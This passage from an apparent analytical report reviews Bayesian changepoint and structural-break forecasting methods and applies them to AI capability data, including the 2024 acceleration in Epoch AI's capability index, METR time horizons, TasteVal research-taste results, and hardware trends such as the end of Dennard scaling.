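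The regimes differed mostly in noise. The carry-over from month to month stayed between 0.89 and 1.01, but the variance of the monthly noise was about 160 times as large between 1979 and 1982 as in the early 1960s. A break in the forecast period can therefore greatly widen the range of outcomes, even if the central forecast hardly moves.

From December 1997 they forecast each of the next 60 months. One forecast assumed that the last regime would continue, and another, the composite forecast, allowed for new breaks. The root mean squared error, a measure of the typical miss that gives large misses extra weight, was 1.58 percentage points for the first and 1.37 for the composite, which is 13% lower. A version that ruled out explosive paths for the interest rate gave nearly identical errors, as did averaging over different numbers of past breaks.

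The composite forecast had a larger advantage over three standard methods. Fitting one equation to the whole sample gave an error of 2.06 points, and a rolling window that used only the latest five years gave 2.00. Discounted least squares, which gives older observations less weight, gave 2.04.

Pesaran and colleagues averaged the errors over all 60 horizons, so these figures do not show how accuracy changed with distance. They did, however, report how often the actual rate fell outside the middle 90% of the forecast distribution, both for the whole period and for its last two years. Their percentages imply the following counts:

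| Months outside the 90% range | No new break | New breaks allowed |
|---|---|---|
| January 1998 to December 2000 (36 months) | 5 | 11 |
| January 2001 to December 2002 (24 months) | 16 | 0 |

A well-calibrated forecast would miss about four months in the first period and two or three in the second. On this measure, the composite forecast did worse than the no-break forecast for three years and much better for the next two. Interest rates fell sharply after 2000, and a separate run of the changepoint model on the later data suggested that a break might have occurred then. The test therefore shows the method performing better once a break occurs and somewhat worse until then. All 60 forecasts start from the same month, so their errors are closely related and provide far less evidence than 60 independent tests would.

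With the average parameter estimates, the last regime's equation settles at an interest rate of about 4.2%, and the equation for a typical regime settles at about 3.4%. Allowing for breaks therefore lowered the central forecast, which also helped because rates then fell. If rates had risen by the same amount, the lower forecast would have increased the error.

The weight on new breaks also depends on a questionable detail. Pesaran and colleagues use a $\text{Beta}(a+n,\,b+1)$ distribution for the monthly chance that the ongoing regime continues, where $n$ is the number of observations in that regime. The added 1 counts the break that ends a regime, but this regime had not ended. With their average estimates of $a$ and $b$ and the regime's 99 months, the formula implies a 51% chance of a break within five years, compared with about 27% without the added 1.

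### How long regimes last

In Chib's model the chance of leaving a regime is the same in every period, so a regime is always more likely to last one year than two, and two than three. Koop and Potter objected that this is unreasonable for some series. They let the duration $d$ of a regime follow a Poisson distribution, which can peak at any length:

$$d - 1 \sim \text{Poisson}(\lambda)$$

The hazard then rises with the age of the regime. If $\lambda$ is 4 and the periods are years, a regime lasts five years on average. The chance that it ends is 2% in its first year, 16% in its third and 34% in its fifth, compared with 20% every year in a constant-hazard model with the same average. A forecaster who had seen only one year of AI progress at a given pace would therefore see almost no chance of an immediate break under the rising-hazard model, but a 20% chance under the constant-hazard model.

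Koop and Potter let $\lambda$ vary from regime to regime around a level that they estimate from past durations, so the analyst does not have to know it. A history of short regimes therefore shortens the expected length of the next one. Koop and Potter also let breaks fall after the end of the sample. This removes the pile-up of probability at the last observation, and the analyst no longer has to fix the number of breaks in the sample in advance. A model with room for ten regimes, for example, may place only two inside the data and the rest in the future.

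The greater flexibility requires more computation because the transition probabilities depend on how long each regime has lasted. The number of calculations rises with the cube of the sample size, which is no obstacle for a short AI series. The data contain no direct information on the duration of regimes that have not started, so if the analyst treats the durations of different regimes as unrelated, the posterior for a future regime's duration is the same as the prior.

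### A few large breaks or many small ones

Economists had mostly used two kinds of model for unstable series. Some allowed one or two breaks of any size and implicitly ruled out later ones. Others let the parameters drift a little every period, in effect allowing a small break at each observation. Koop and Potter built a model that nearly includes both as special cases and used the data to choose between them. They applied it to US output growth and inflation and found more breaks than earlier work had. Their estimates resembled continuous drift more than a few jumps, although many economists had attributed the calmer US economy after 1984 to one abrupt change.

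The choice matters for a forecast even when both models imply the same average amount of change. Suppose again that the AI index grows by 15 points a year. In the first version, the growth rate changes every year by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. In the second, it has a 10% chance of changing each year, and any change has a standard deviation of 6.3 points. In both versions, the yearly change has a variance of 4, and total growth over three years has an average of 45 points and a standard deviation of 7.5.

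| Over three years | Small change every year | Rare large change |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that growth stays at exactly 15 points a year | 0% | 73% |
| Chance that total growth misses 45 points by more than 20 | 0.8% | 4% |

Rare large breaks make both an unbroken trend and extreme outcomes more likely. For a planner who cares mostly about a sudden acceleration or stop, the second model's risk estimate would be five times as large. A short, noisy record would hardly distinguish the two models, because a large break and a run of small changes in the same direction can produce nearly the same data.

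Koop and Potter also let each new regime depend partly on the one before it, as in a drifting series. Pesaran and colleagues instead draw the new parameters from the distribution of all regimes, so after an unusually fast regime the forecast moves back towards the historical average. In the AI example with a 15% yearly chance of a break, drawing new growth rates from a distribution that averages 10 points a year gives expected growth of about 41 points over three years. If new regimes were centred on the present rate of 15, the expected total would stay at 45 and breaks would only widen the range.

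For AI, as with recurring regimes, the better choice depends on what is causing the present pace. If the cause is a surge in spending, progress is more likely to return towards earlier rates, but if it is a lasting gain in knowledge, the latest rate is more likely to continue.

### Learning after a break

Right after a break, the forecaster has almost no data from the new regime. Maheu and Gordon (2008), in *Learning, forecasting and structural breaks*, derive a predictive distribution that includes the possibility of a break before the next observation. Their procedure also gives a probability for each possible date of the latest break. They use a subjective prior for the parameters after a break, as Pesaran and colleagues note, rather than estimating a higher-level distribution from past regimes. They stress that this prior must match what the forecaster considers plausible.

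The estimate of growth after a break can depend heavily on the prior for the new rate. Suppose we know that a break has just happened, the prior for the new growth rate has a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of 4, and the yearly figures have noise with a standard deviation of 3. If growth in the first year is 16 points, the estimate of the new rate rises to 13.8. After two years at 16 it is 14.7, and after five it is 15.4. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the estimate would be only 10.6 after the first year and 12.1 after the fifth. Five years is a long time in AI forecasting, so an overconfident prior could dominate the estimate for most of the period that matters.

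In practice the forecaster does not know whether a break has happened. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, give an exact method for updating this judgment with every new observation. They keep a probability for each possible run length, the time since the last break. When a new figure $x_t$ arrives, each run either grows by one period or ends:

$$\Pr(r_t = r+1,\; x_{1:t}) = \Pr(r_{t-1}=r,\; x_{1:t-1})\;\pi_r\;\bigl(1-H(r+1)\bigr)$$

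$$\Pr(r_t = 0,\; x_{1:t}) = \sum_r \Pr(r_{t-1}=r,\; x_{1:t-1})\;\pi_r\;H(r+1)$$

Here $r_t$ is the run length after the figure for period $t$, and $x_{1:t}$ stands for all figures so far. The term $\pi_r$ is the probability density that a run of length $r$ gave to the new figure, using only data from that run. $H$ is the hazard function, the chance that a run ends at a given age. The user calculates it from an assumed distribution of the time between breaks:

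$$H(\tau) = \frac{\Pr(\text{gap}=\tau)}{\Pr(\text{gap}\ge\tau)}$$

Normalising the results, as in Hamilton's filter, turns them into probabilities. The overall forecast averages the forecasts for each run length, weighted by these probabilities.

This example uses the prior and noise from the one above, a constant hazard of 10% a year, and a regime that begins just before the first observation. The index grows by 8 points in the first year, 8 in the second and 16 in the third.

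After the first year, only one run can explain the figure. It continues with probability 90% and ends with probability 10%.

In the second year, the run that began in year one predicts growth of 8.7 points, because it combines the prior average of 10 with the first year's observation of 8. A new run would predict 10. Growth in the second year is again 8, which fits the old run slightly better, with a density of 0.102 compared with 0.074 for a new run. Multiplying these densities by 0.9 and 0.1, normalising, and applying the hazard again gives the old run an 83% probability of continuing into the third year.

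The third figure, 16, is far above the 8.4 that the old run now predicts. The old run gives 16 a density of 0.011, while a new run gives it 0.039, more than three times as much.

| Years in the present run | After year 1 | After year 2 | After year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the next figure starts a new regime) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 90% | 7% | 24% |
| 2 | – | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | – | – | 59% |

There is a 24% probability that the third figure belongs to a new regime, which would make the current run one year long, but the most probable explanation is still that no break has occurred. The forecast for year four is 11.4 points. If the figure for year four is also 16, a break just before year three becomes the most probable explanation and the forecast rises to 13.0.

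With a hazard of 30% instead of 10%, the same three figures give a 40% probability that the latest run is one year old and only a 21% probability that no break has happened. The user's choice of hazard therefore affects the estimated probabilities of past breaks. It affects the probability of a future break more directly, because a constant hazard is the chance of a break before the next observation. The first row of the table therefore stays at 10%, the hazard the user supplied, whatever the data are.

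Adams and MacKay demonstrated the method on three series and set the hazard by hand for each. They expected one break per 250 observations in rock measurements from a drilled well and in daily returns of the Dow Jones share index, and one per 1,000 weeks in a record of British coal-mining disasters. In the well data, the estimated run length dropped when the average changed abruptly. They did not compare their forecasts with those of any other method, so the paper supports the algorithm for tracking breaks but provides no evidence that it forecasts better.

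### Whether break models improve forecasts

Pesaran and colleagues provide the most direct evidence here that allowing for future breaks helps. The evidence comes from one series and one starting date, and a break probably occurred during the test, which would have favoured the more complex model. Conditions also favoured the more complex model when Krolzig tested a switching model on the 1990/91 recession. Pesaran and colleagues expect a forecast that assumes no new breaks to do well when the last regime has supplied plenty of data and a new break within the forecast period is unlikely.

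The three standard methods in their test were also weak benchmarks. Clark and McCracken (2009) pooled results across models, horizons and variables, and found that fixed rolling windows and discounted least squares were consistently among the worst methods. Model averaging and Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls uncertain estimates towards a common value, were consistently among the best. Economists do not agree on this ranking, and Giacomini and White (2006) favour rolling regressions. But if Clark and McCracken are right, the 13% gain over the no-break forecast better measures what the break model added than the gain of about a third over the three standard methods.

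Their result also suggests that the Treasury-bill forecast may owe part of its success to shrinkage. Pesaran and colleagues similarly explain that their method pulls the parameters of new regimes towards the average of past ones. A forecaster could get some of this benefit more simply by pulling the estimated growth rate towards a long-run average, without modelling breaks.

Simple methods can also adapt to breaks that have already happened. *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change* (2010), a Bank of England working paper, compares two strategies. One monitors the data for a break and then combines forecasts from models with and without the older data. The other always gives recent observations more weight. The paper ranks the simple methods analytically when breaks recur at random in a simple model, but it finds no such ranking when breaks are one-off. The best way to discount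 old data therefore depends on the kind of breaks the forecaster expects, and a changepoint model requires the same judgment.

The *SynForecast* experiment on jumps in level used five sets of 300 artificial series, each with 144 monthly observations. Each series had two versions, identical except that one contained a single jump three times as large as the typical standard deviation of the series. A smoothing method, a neural network and a method that repeats the last season then forecast the last 18 months of both versions. When the jump came six months before the forecast began, the smoothing method handled it far better than the other two.

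The method that repeats the last season copies twelve months, the first six of which come from before the jump. It uses those six twice to fill 18 months, so 12 of its 18 forecasts don't reflect the new level. The smoothing method updates its estimate of the level as new data arrive.

The experiment also placed a jump inside the 18-month forecast period. None of the three methods has an explicit break probability that would widen its range in advance, and the experiment did not include a Bayesian changepoint model. It tested jumps in level, which are an easier problem than changes in growth rate.

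### How much data the applications had

The changepoint applications used far longer records than AI forecasters have. For the three Adams and MacKay series, the table gives the number of breaks that their chosen hazard implies.

| Application | Observations | Breaks | Source of the break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury-bill rate (Pesaran and colleagues) | 606 months | 6 found | Data and a vague prior |
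| Well measurements (Adams and MacKay) | 4,050 | About 16 expected | Chosen by hand |
| Dow Jones returns (Adams and MacKay) | About 750 days | 3 expected | Chosen by hand |
| Coal-mining disasters (Adams and MacKay) | About 5,800 weeks | About 6 expected | Chosen by hand |
| Artificial series (*SynForecast*) | 144 months each | 1 inserted | None |

The number of regimes matters more than the number of observations when estimating the distribution of break sizes. Pesaran and colleagues found that, even with six breaks, the estimates for all regimes clustered around the common average if they set the prior for the spread between regimes too low. Their other priors made little difference.

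Suppose an analyst knew the growth rate of every past regime exactly, and these rates came from a normal distribution. With seven regimes, as in the Treasury-bill data, the 95% confidence range for the standard deviation between regimes would be 0.64 to 2.2 times the estimate. With two regimes, it would be 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. For an AI index that grew by 8 points a year and then by 15, the estimated standard deviation is about 5 points, with a range from 2 to almost 160. If the true value is near 2, growth in the next regime will probably be much like growth in the last two, but if it is near 160, the next regime could have almost any growth rate.

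## Breaks reported in AI capability data, and how well they are established

The best-known break in AI capability data is the acceleration of the ECI in 2024. It is based on only 17 observations, whereas the changepoint models above used hundreds or thousands.

### Fitting a line with one bend

Epoch AI calculated index scores for 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 frontier points. It then fitted a line with one bend:

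$$y_t = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\;t-\tau) + u_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the score, $b$ is the slope before the break date $\tau$, and $b+c$ is the slope after it. The term with $c$ is zero up to $\tau$, so the two segments meet there. For a given $\tau$, the model can be fitted by ordinary least squares. Epoch AI tried 5,000 candidate dates, leaving out both ends of the period, and kept the one with the smallest sum of squared errors.

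The best date was 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after, a break size of 1.85.

A bent line can never fit worse than a straight one, because it becomes a straight line when $c$ is zero. Epoch AI therefore compared the two with criteria that penalise extra parameters, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria:

$$\text{AIC} = n\ln\frac{\text{RSS}}{n} + 2k, \qquad \text{BIC} = n\ln\frac{\text{RSS}}{n} + k\ln n$$

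RSS is the sum of squared errors, $n$ the number of points and $k$ the number of parameters. Lower values are better.

| | Straight line | Line with one bend |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 | 4 |
| Sum of squared errors (implied by the AIC) | 237 | 138 |
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 |

The AIC values differ by 5.2, which gives an evidence ratio of $e^{5.2/2}$, or 13.5, in favour of the bend. Epoch AI also resampled the 17 points with replacement 2,000 times. The bent line had the better AIC in 90% of the resamples and the better BIC in about 80%.

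A similar resampling of the whole dataset gave 90% intervals of 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier slope, 13 to 18 points a year for the later slope, and 1.3 to 3.1 for the break size. The 90% interval for the date was 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. The rise in pace is therefore much better established than its date.

### How much 17 points can show

The AIC is reliable only when there are many observations per parameter. For small samples, statisticians usually add a correction, which Epoch AI did not apply:

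$$\text{AICc} = \text{AIC} + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

The correction adds 0.9 to the straight line's AIC and 3.3 to the bent line's, so the gap narrows from 5.2 to 2.7 and the evidence ratio falls from 13.5 to about 4. Epoch AI's parameter counts also leave out the noise variance, which the analyst has to estimate too. Counting it lowers the ratio to about 2.

The points are also unevenly spread. Only six come before the break, and four of those date from December 2021 to March 2022. A line through the first five, ending with GPT-4 in March 2023, rises by about 15 points a year, as fast as the line after the break. Over the next 13 months the record score rose by only 1.5 points. The pre-break slope of 8.3 points a year averages these fast and nearly flat periods, so the break may mark the end of a pause. The early scores are too uncertain to settle this, since the interval for GPT-4 runs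 from 114.6 to 132.7. But a two-regime model that uses 8 points a year as its slow rate may be assuming a rate at which the index never grew for long.

Epoch AI has revised one frontier point since the analysis. It had dated a score of 132.3 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to May 2024, but its September 2026 data list two versions of that model, one from May 2024 with 127.2 points and one from September 2024 with 132.7. On these figures, the May version did not set a record, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June with 130 points, did. Replacing the May Gemini point with the Claude point raises the corrected evidence ratio in favor of a break from about 4 to about 7, though a result that depends this much on one model is still fragile.

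### Searching for the date

Testing for a break at the 5% level, at one date chosen in advance, carries a 5% chance of a false positive. Trying many dates and keeping the most significant one raises that chance. With five independent tests it would be $1-0.95^5$, or 23%. Neighbouring dates share nearly all their data, so testing 5,000 candidate dates is far from running 5,000 independent tests, but the ordinary critical values are still too low.

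*Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) derives the large-sample distribution of the largest test statistic found when an analyst searches over possible break dates. In a large sample where one coefficient may change, the 5% critical value is 3.8 for a date fixed in advance. It rises to about 9 if the analyst searches the middle 70% of the sample.

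The sums of squared errors above give a test statistic for the bend:

$$F = \frac{237-138}{138/14} \approx 10$$

With 17 points and a date fixed in advance, the critical value would be 4.6 and the break would pass easily, but it only narrowly passes Andrews's critical value. This comparison is rough because his values assume a large sample and variables without a trend.

With so few points, simulation works better. The analyst generates many series from a straight line plus noise, runs the full search on each, and counts how often the best break date gives a statistic at least as large as the one from the real data. Epoch AI's resampling draws from the real points, so it measures how stable the result is but not how often the search would find a break in data without one.

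### How often a search finds a break that is not there

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the statistical method behind the ECI, tested how often such a search raises a false alarm. The researchers simulated models and benchmarks, made the models' capabilities improve faster from a known date, and kept only the benchmark scores, which are all a real analyst would have. They then estimated the capabilities from the scores and fitted a line with one bend to the frontier. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the two slopes exceeded a threshold.

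With moderate noise and all models accelerating, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Noise affected detection time most, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. A larger acceleration hardly sped up detection.

When Ho and colleagues generated data with no acceleration, the method still reported one in 38% of cases on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, it would therefore be at most 2.6 times (1/0.38) as likely to report one when progress has sped up as when it has not. Such a report would raise a forecaster's probability of an acceleration from 20% to at most 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

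In the real data, Ho and colleagues also found a break of size 1.95 in April 2024. This is just below their threshold of 2, so their own detection rule would not have flagged it. Epoch AI's break in the same month does not independently confirm theirs, because both analyses use the same method and much of the same data.

The 38% figure shows how easily a flexible line bends to fit noise, but it does not apply directly to Epoch AI's result, because a threshold on the slope ratio is a cruder test than the AIC.

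### Eight curves on four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a test closer to what forecasters do. It compared eight kinds of curve: a straight line, a line with at most one break, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five smooth curves that get steeper with time. It fitted each one to early data, predicted the later data, then moved the cutoff forward by one observation and repeated the process. The main criterion, chosen in advance, was the error over the six months after each cutoff.

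Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. However, several smooth curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML's set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not targeted these conditions. The series also includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real break.

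The three measures that accelerated overlap. The mathematics index draws on MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and a mock version of the AIME competition, all of which Ho and colleagues also list among the benchmarks behind their capability scores. The measures also concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so laboratories can train models by trial and error. Epoch AI warns that tasks without such checks may not have sped up as much.

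The separate lines also have an advantage that a forecaster would not have had, because Epoch AI separated reasoning from non-reasoning models after seeing that reasoning models had done well. Testing on later data guards against curves that fit noise, but not against categories chosen with hindsight.

If reasoning and non-reasoning models follow separate lines, that may explain why the bent line places the break in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's September 2026 update puts the reasoning trend at 14 points a year and the non-reasoning trend at 6. On 12 September 2024, when the reasoning line begins, it is at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line is at 132.6. The 4.7-point gap equals about four months of progress at the reasoning trend's pace. Because the bent line is continuous, it has to steepen before September 2024 to reach the higher level.

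A forecaster who uses the earlier date would therefore be mixing a break in level with a break in growth rate.

### Doubling times that depend on the start date

Epoch AI found a break in the time horizon in October 2024, when its growth rate rose by 40%. That is less than half the ECI's increase, and the date falls outside the 90% interval for the ECI break. METR's shift from a seven-month to a four-month doubling time would be a 75% increase in the growth rate. These estimates all show progress speeding up in 2024, but they differ on the month and the size of the increase.

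METR's fitted trends also depend on the start date. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time at 196 days for data since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. If growth had been steady, the start date would make little difference apart from noise. The shortening could come from one break, a gradual acceleration, or a few high scores at the end of the data.

The table uses the horizons from Epoch AI's analysis to show how much the last score can affect the doubling time. Each doubling time is in months and is calculated from the first and last model in the window.

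| First model | Ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (19 November 2025) | Ending with Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 5.5 | 4.3 |

Extending the window by five days shortens the doubling time by about a month, as much as starting the window 15 months later does. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 289 minutes, with an interval from 109 to 1,225 minutes. A line fitted to all the points would depend less on the last one, but in a short series the last few still strongly affect the fit.

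In March 2026 METR corrected its model, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is 0.32 of a doubling, so even if it all fell on the last model in a two-year window, an 89-day doubling time would lengthen by only about four days. Most of the difference in doubling time between start dates therefore remains after the correction.

### A reported break in December 2025

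*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reported a more recent and much larger break. The paper measured how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results, which it calls experimental research taste. The model being tested plans experiments for one of eight machine-learning tasks, and a second AI model, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Each attempt may use 40 hours on an Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. The baseline for each task was the best attempt by a human expert under the same limits.

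Two measures come from the same runs. The compute multiplier compares how much computing time the expert and the model need to reach the same score. A model that needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 has a multiplier of 2. The performance multiplier compares their final scores, regardless of how quickly each reached them.

Jaffe and Sherburn fitted separate lines before and after every possible break date that left at least three models on each side. They also simulated 3,000 series without a break and ran the same search on each, so their significance levels account for testing many dates.

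| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Best break date | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Largest F statistic | 26.5 | 7.2 |
| Significance allowing for the search | p < 0.001 | p = 0.12 |
| Doubling time before the break | 14.0 months | No separate estimate |
| Doubling time after the break | 3.0 months | No separate estimate |
| Doubling time over the whole period | – | 14.6 months |

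For the performance multiplier, Jaffe and Sherburn fitted their trends to 17 models. If the break date had been fixed in advance, an F statistic of 7.2 would have a significance level of about 0.008 in the ordinary tables and look like strong evidence of a break. Once the simulation allows for the search for a break date, the level is 0.12, and such a result could easily be chance.

The compute multiplier easily passes the stricter test, and its break also survives most changes to the method. When Jaffe and Sherburn removed the two newest models, 82% of resamples still showed a significant break, and in every other variation at least 91% did. The date of the break is less certain. It fell on 11 December in 48% of resamples and on the release of GPT-5.4 the following March in another 20%. The 95% interval for the doubling time is 6.6 to 54 months before the break and 1.7 to 5.0 months after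 it.

The same set of runs can show a large break in the compute multiplier and no clear break in the performance multiplier, probably because of how scores relate to computing time. Scores usually rise quickly at first and then level off, so late in a run a slightly better score can take many more hours. A small gain in final score can then correspond to a large saving in computing time. From GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose 1.6-fold, from 0.70 to 1.14, while the compute multiplier rose eightfold, from 0.28 to 2.30. Once models reach the flat part of the experts' curve, even steady growth in the quality of results could make the compute multiplier accelerate.

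If computing time limits AI research, the compute multiplier is closer to what a forecaster needs, but it depends on more assumptions. Weak models never reach the experts' scores, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare these models with GPT-4 instead. They convert between the GPT-4 and expert scales using models that they can measure on both. The conversion factor varies up to ninefold between tasks.

A forecast can depend heavily on which measure it uses. Jaffe and Sherburn put their post-break rate into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI might automate AI research. The probability that improving research taste alone would make progress self-reinforcing rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations because the tasks are small, easy to score, and don't involve choosing which problems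 to study.

The ECI shows no corresponding break in December 2025. When Jaffe and Sherburn plotted the compute multiplier against the ECI instead of the date, the trend still broke at GPT-5.2, with the doubling interval falling from 15.7 index points to 4.6. If the break is real, research taste began improving faster relative to general capability.

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which may indicate another acceleration after October 2025. In a rough check using public ECI scores, Anthropic's best score rose by 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The second rate is 1.7 times the first, or 1.4 times if the second period is extended to mid-August, because no Claude model had beaten Fable 5 by then.

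The frontier as a whole sped up less than Anthropic did, if at all. Across all companies, the best score rose by about 15 points a year in the first period and by 14 to 18 in the second, depending on the same choice of end date. In September 2025 Anthropic's best model was three points behind OpenAI's GPT-5, and by June 2026 Anthropic held the record, so part of its acceleration was catching up with OpenAI. A forecaster should not apply METR's factor of two to the whole industry.

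### Whether the scale produced the break

If the measuring scale stretched around 2024, steady progress would look like an acceleration. The ECI is open to this because few benchmarks are useful for both old and new models. In the method of Ho and colleagues, the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ how sharply scores rise with capability. Models that took both old and new benchmarks link the two ends of the scale. If those links are poor, a point in 2025 may stand for less progress than a point in 2022.

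In one of several checks on the scale, Ho and colleagues refitted it 100 times with random subsets of the benchmarks. The frontier's average pace was 0.55 units a year in the main analysis and between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95% of the refits. These units differ from ECI points. The check covers only the average pace, and the pace before and after 2024 could each vary more.

The analysis also tested whether laboratories had trained their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose results laboratories publish than on those they do not, about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. A one-off gain of this size is much too small to explain a doubling of pace that has lasted well over a year.

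The time horizon uses a different scale, and the distortion Fithian found in it works in the opposite direction, slowing measured growth above 30 minutes. The frontier reached 30 minutes in October 2024, the same month to which Epoch AI dates the acceleration, so correcting for this distortion should make the acceleration larger.

A distorted scale is therefore unlikely to explain the whole of the 2024 acceleration. A narrower but stronger objection is that the measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, so the acceleration may have been real in those fields without extending to everything else AI models do.

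### A break or a smooth curve

Epoch AI's first analysis compared a bent line only with a straight one and left smooth growth for later work. The simplest smooth alternative adds a squared term:

$$y_t = a + b\,t + d\,t^2 + u_t$$

The pace of the smooth curve, fitted to the same 17 points, rises by 2.6 points a year every year. Its corrected AIC is 47.9, compared with 47.0 for the bent line and 49.7 for the straight one. The evidence ratio favors the bent line over the smooth curve by only about 1.6, so data up to the end of 2025 give little basis for choosing between them.

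The scores published in 2026 are a fairer test, because none of the three fits used them. The table extends each fit to the dates of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which set the records in June and September.

| | June 2026 | September 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 156.9 | 159.5 | 173.9 |
| Line with one bend | 162.9 | 166.6 | 187.0 |
| Smooth curve | 163.4 | 167.6 | 194.4 |
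| Epoch AI's score for the record model | 162.5 | 167 | – |

Every record in 2026 was above the straight line, and the gap grew from 3 points in February to more than 7 in September. This makes the case for a faster pace considerably stronger than when Epoch AI first reported the break. The bent line and the smooth curve were both within a point of the actual scores.

The scores since reasoning models arrived do not distinguish between them either. Epoch AI describes the growth from September 2024 to June 2026 as linear, and a straight line fits the 13 records closely. But adding a squared term again gives a pace that increases by about 2.6 points per year each year, with a 95% range of roughly −3 to 8. The data are consistent with a constant pace, the smooth curve, and a slowly falling pace.

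The choice between the smooth curve and the fit with a bend makes little difference to forecasts up to the end of 2026. By the end of 2027 the two fits are 7 points apart, about half a year of progress at the present rate. They also give different reasons for uncertainty about later years. On the smooth curve, progress keeps accelerating without any new event. With a bend, the pace stays at 15.5 points a year until another break, so the forecaster needs a separate estimate of how likely that is.

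### A plateau or a temporary catch-up

Progress may also be a sum of S-curves, one for each major training method. Each method yields small gains at first, then large ones, then diminishing ones. If so, the acceleration of 2024 was the start of the steep part of the curve for reasoning models, and progress will plateau unless another method takes over.

The steep part of an S-curve is nearly straight. On a standard logistic curve, the slope stays within 10% of its maximum between 34% and 66% of the curve's full height. The trend for reasoning models rose by about 25 points between September 2024 and June 2026. If those points were the middle third of a logistic curve, about 27 more would remain before the ceiling. Gaining them would take almost two years at 14 points a year, and longer once the expected slowdown is included.

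This calculation shows only that the data are compatible with a plateau. It does not estimate the plateau's level. A sum of S-curves also does not have to level off. If laboratories keep finding new methods at a steady rate, each new curve can rise as the last one flattens, and the total may look like a straight line for decades.

Popst argues that laboratories are expanding expensive methods from a low base, which leads to a similar forecast for a different reason. Growth would slow when the next expansion costs too much, even if the method still worked. If the cheap gains had been used up in the first year, the pace should already have begun to fall, but the index shows no sign of that. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

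The steady pace is evidence against a catch-up that lasted only a year. It does little to rule out one that lasts three or four years, because until a temporary acceleration ends, it produces the same data as a permanent one.

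## Breaks in hardware and training-compute series

Records of AI capability go back only a few years, and the acceleration of 2024 is the only break that several of them share. Records of computer hardware and training compute go back decades and contain more breaks.

### Clock speed and transistor counts

Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Intel's 4004 processor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, and Nvidia's H100 had 80 billion in 2022. The average doubling time was about two years both before and after 2000, so these chips show no lasting break in half a century. However, three chips are too few to rule out shorter changes in the growth rate, and part of the increase came from larger chips.

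The trend in clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, broke after 2004. Intel's processors went from 16 megahertz in 1985 to 3,800 in 2004, a rise of 33% a year. Its fastest desktop chip of 2024 reached 6,200 megahertz, an average rise of about 2.5% a year over those 20 years. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) described clock speed as stalled and projected only modest gains for programs that run as a single sequence of steps.

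The cause was the end of Dennard scaling, a rule about the heat that chips give off. The power a transistor uses is roughly

$$P = C V^2 f$$

where $C$ is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), $V$ the voltage and $f$ the clock speed. For decades, engineers who shrank a transistor's dimensions by a factor $k$ could also divide $C$ and $V$ by $k$ and multiply $f$ by $k$. Power per transistor then fell by a factor of $k^2$. Since $k^2$ times as many transistors fitted into the same area, the chip ran no hotter. In the mid-2000s, engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because the transistors would have leaked too much current. With $k$ = 1.4 and a fixed voltage, the same step doubles the heat per unit of area.

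Manufacturers therefore stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on each chip. In a talk reported by Data Center Knowledge, Shekhar Borkar of Qualcomm pointed out that total processing power kept rising through these added cores after clock speeds levelled off.

If the old trend had continued, clock speed would have risen about 300-fold in the 20 years after 2004, instead of 1.6-fold. A forecaster who used that trend to predict total computing power would have been far too optimistic, and one who used transistor counts would have done much better. Clock speed is the better guide for programs that cannot divide their work among cores, because they gained little from the extra transistors.

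### Chip prices

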